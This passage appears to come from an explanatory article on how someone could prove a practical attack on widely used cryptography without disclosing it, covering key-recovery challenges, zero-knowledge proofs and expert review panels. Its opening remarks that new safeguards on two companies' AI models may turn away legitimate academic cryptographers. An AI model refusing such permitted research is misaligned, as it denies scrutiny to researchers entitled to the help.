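Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should slow outsiders who rely on those models, but they will not affect a government that has its own model. They may also turn away the academic cryptographers whose scrutiny Goldwasser wants.

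### Proving a weakness without revealing it

People who distrust the NSA, as many cryptographers do, might want better evidence than its word. If an attack is practical, the finder can easily prove that it works on keys of a given size without revealing the method. An outsider generates ten new key pairs and publishes only the public keys, and the finder returns the private keys. This would have worked for HAWK's smallest keys, but it cannot work for an attack that still needs 2^100 steps.

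The finder could demonstrate such an attack on a smaller curve instead. But a company with huge data centres might solve a small example by ordinary methods and claim to have used the attack, so outsiders would need to know how many steps the computation took.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle settle that. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s as a way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement might be "I have a program that recovers keys on this curve in fewer than a million steps", and the checker would never see the program. For an attack too slow to run at full size, the finder could try to prove in the same way that it has a valid mathematical argument for how much computing the attack would need. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the program or checking the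 argument directly. Many efficient proof systems also rely on elliptic curves, so the finder would have to choose one that does not.

The statement would still reduce secrecy a little, because it has to name the algorithm and indicate roughly how weak it is. Operators need those two facts to plan their migration, and so far the companies and the government have withheld both.

An easier option is to show the attack to a few outside experts and let them vouch for it, as CIRG did for the lattice papers. Dan Kaminsky tried this in 2008 to persuade people who doubted the DNS flaw he had found, and one of the companies he told published the details by mistake. A panel of experts reviewing these weaknesses might have to keep them secret for years, whereas Kaminsky needed secrecy for less than a month.
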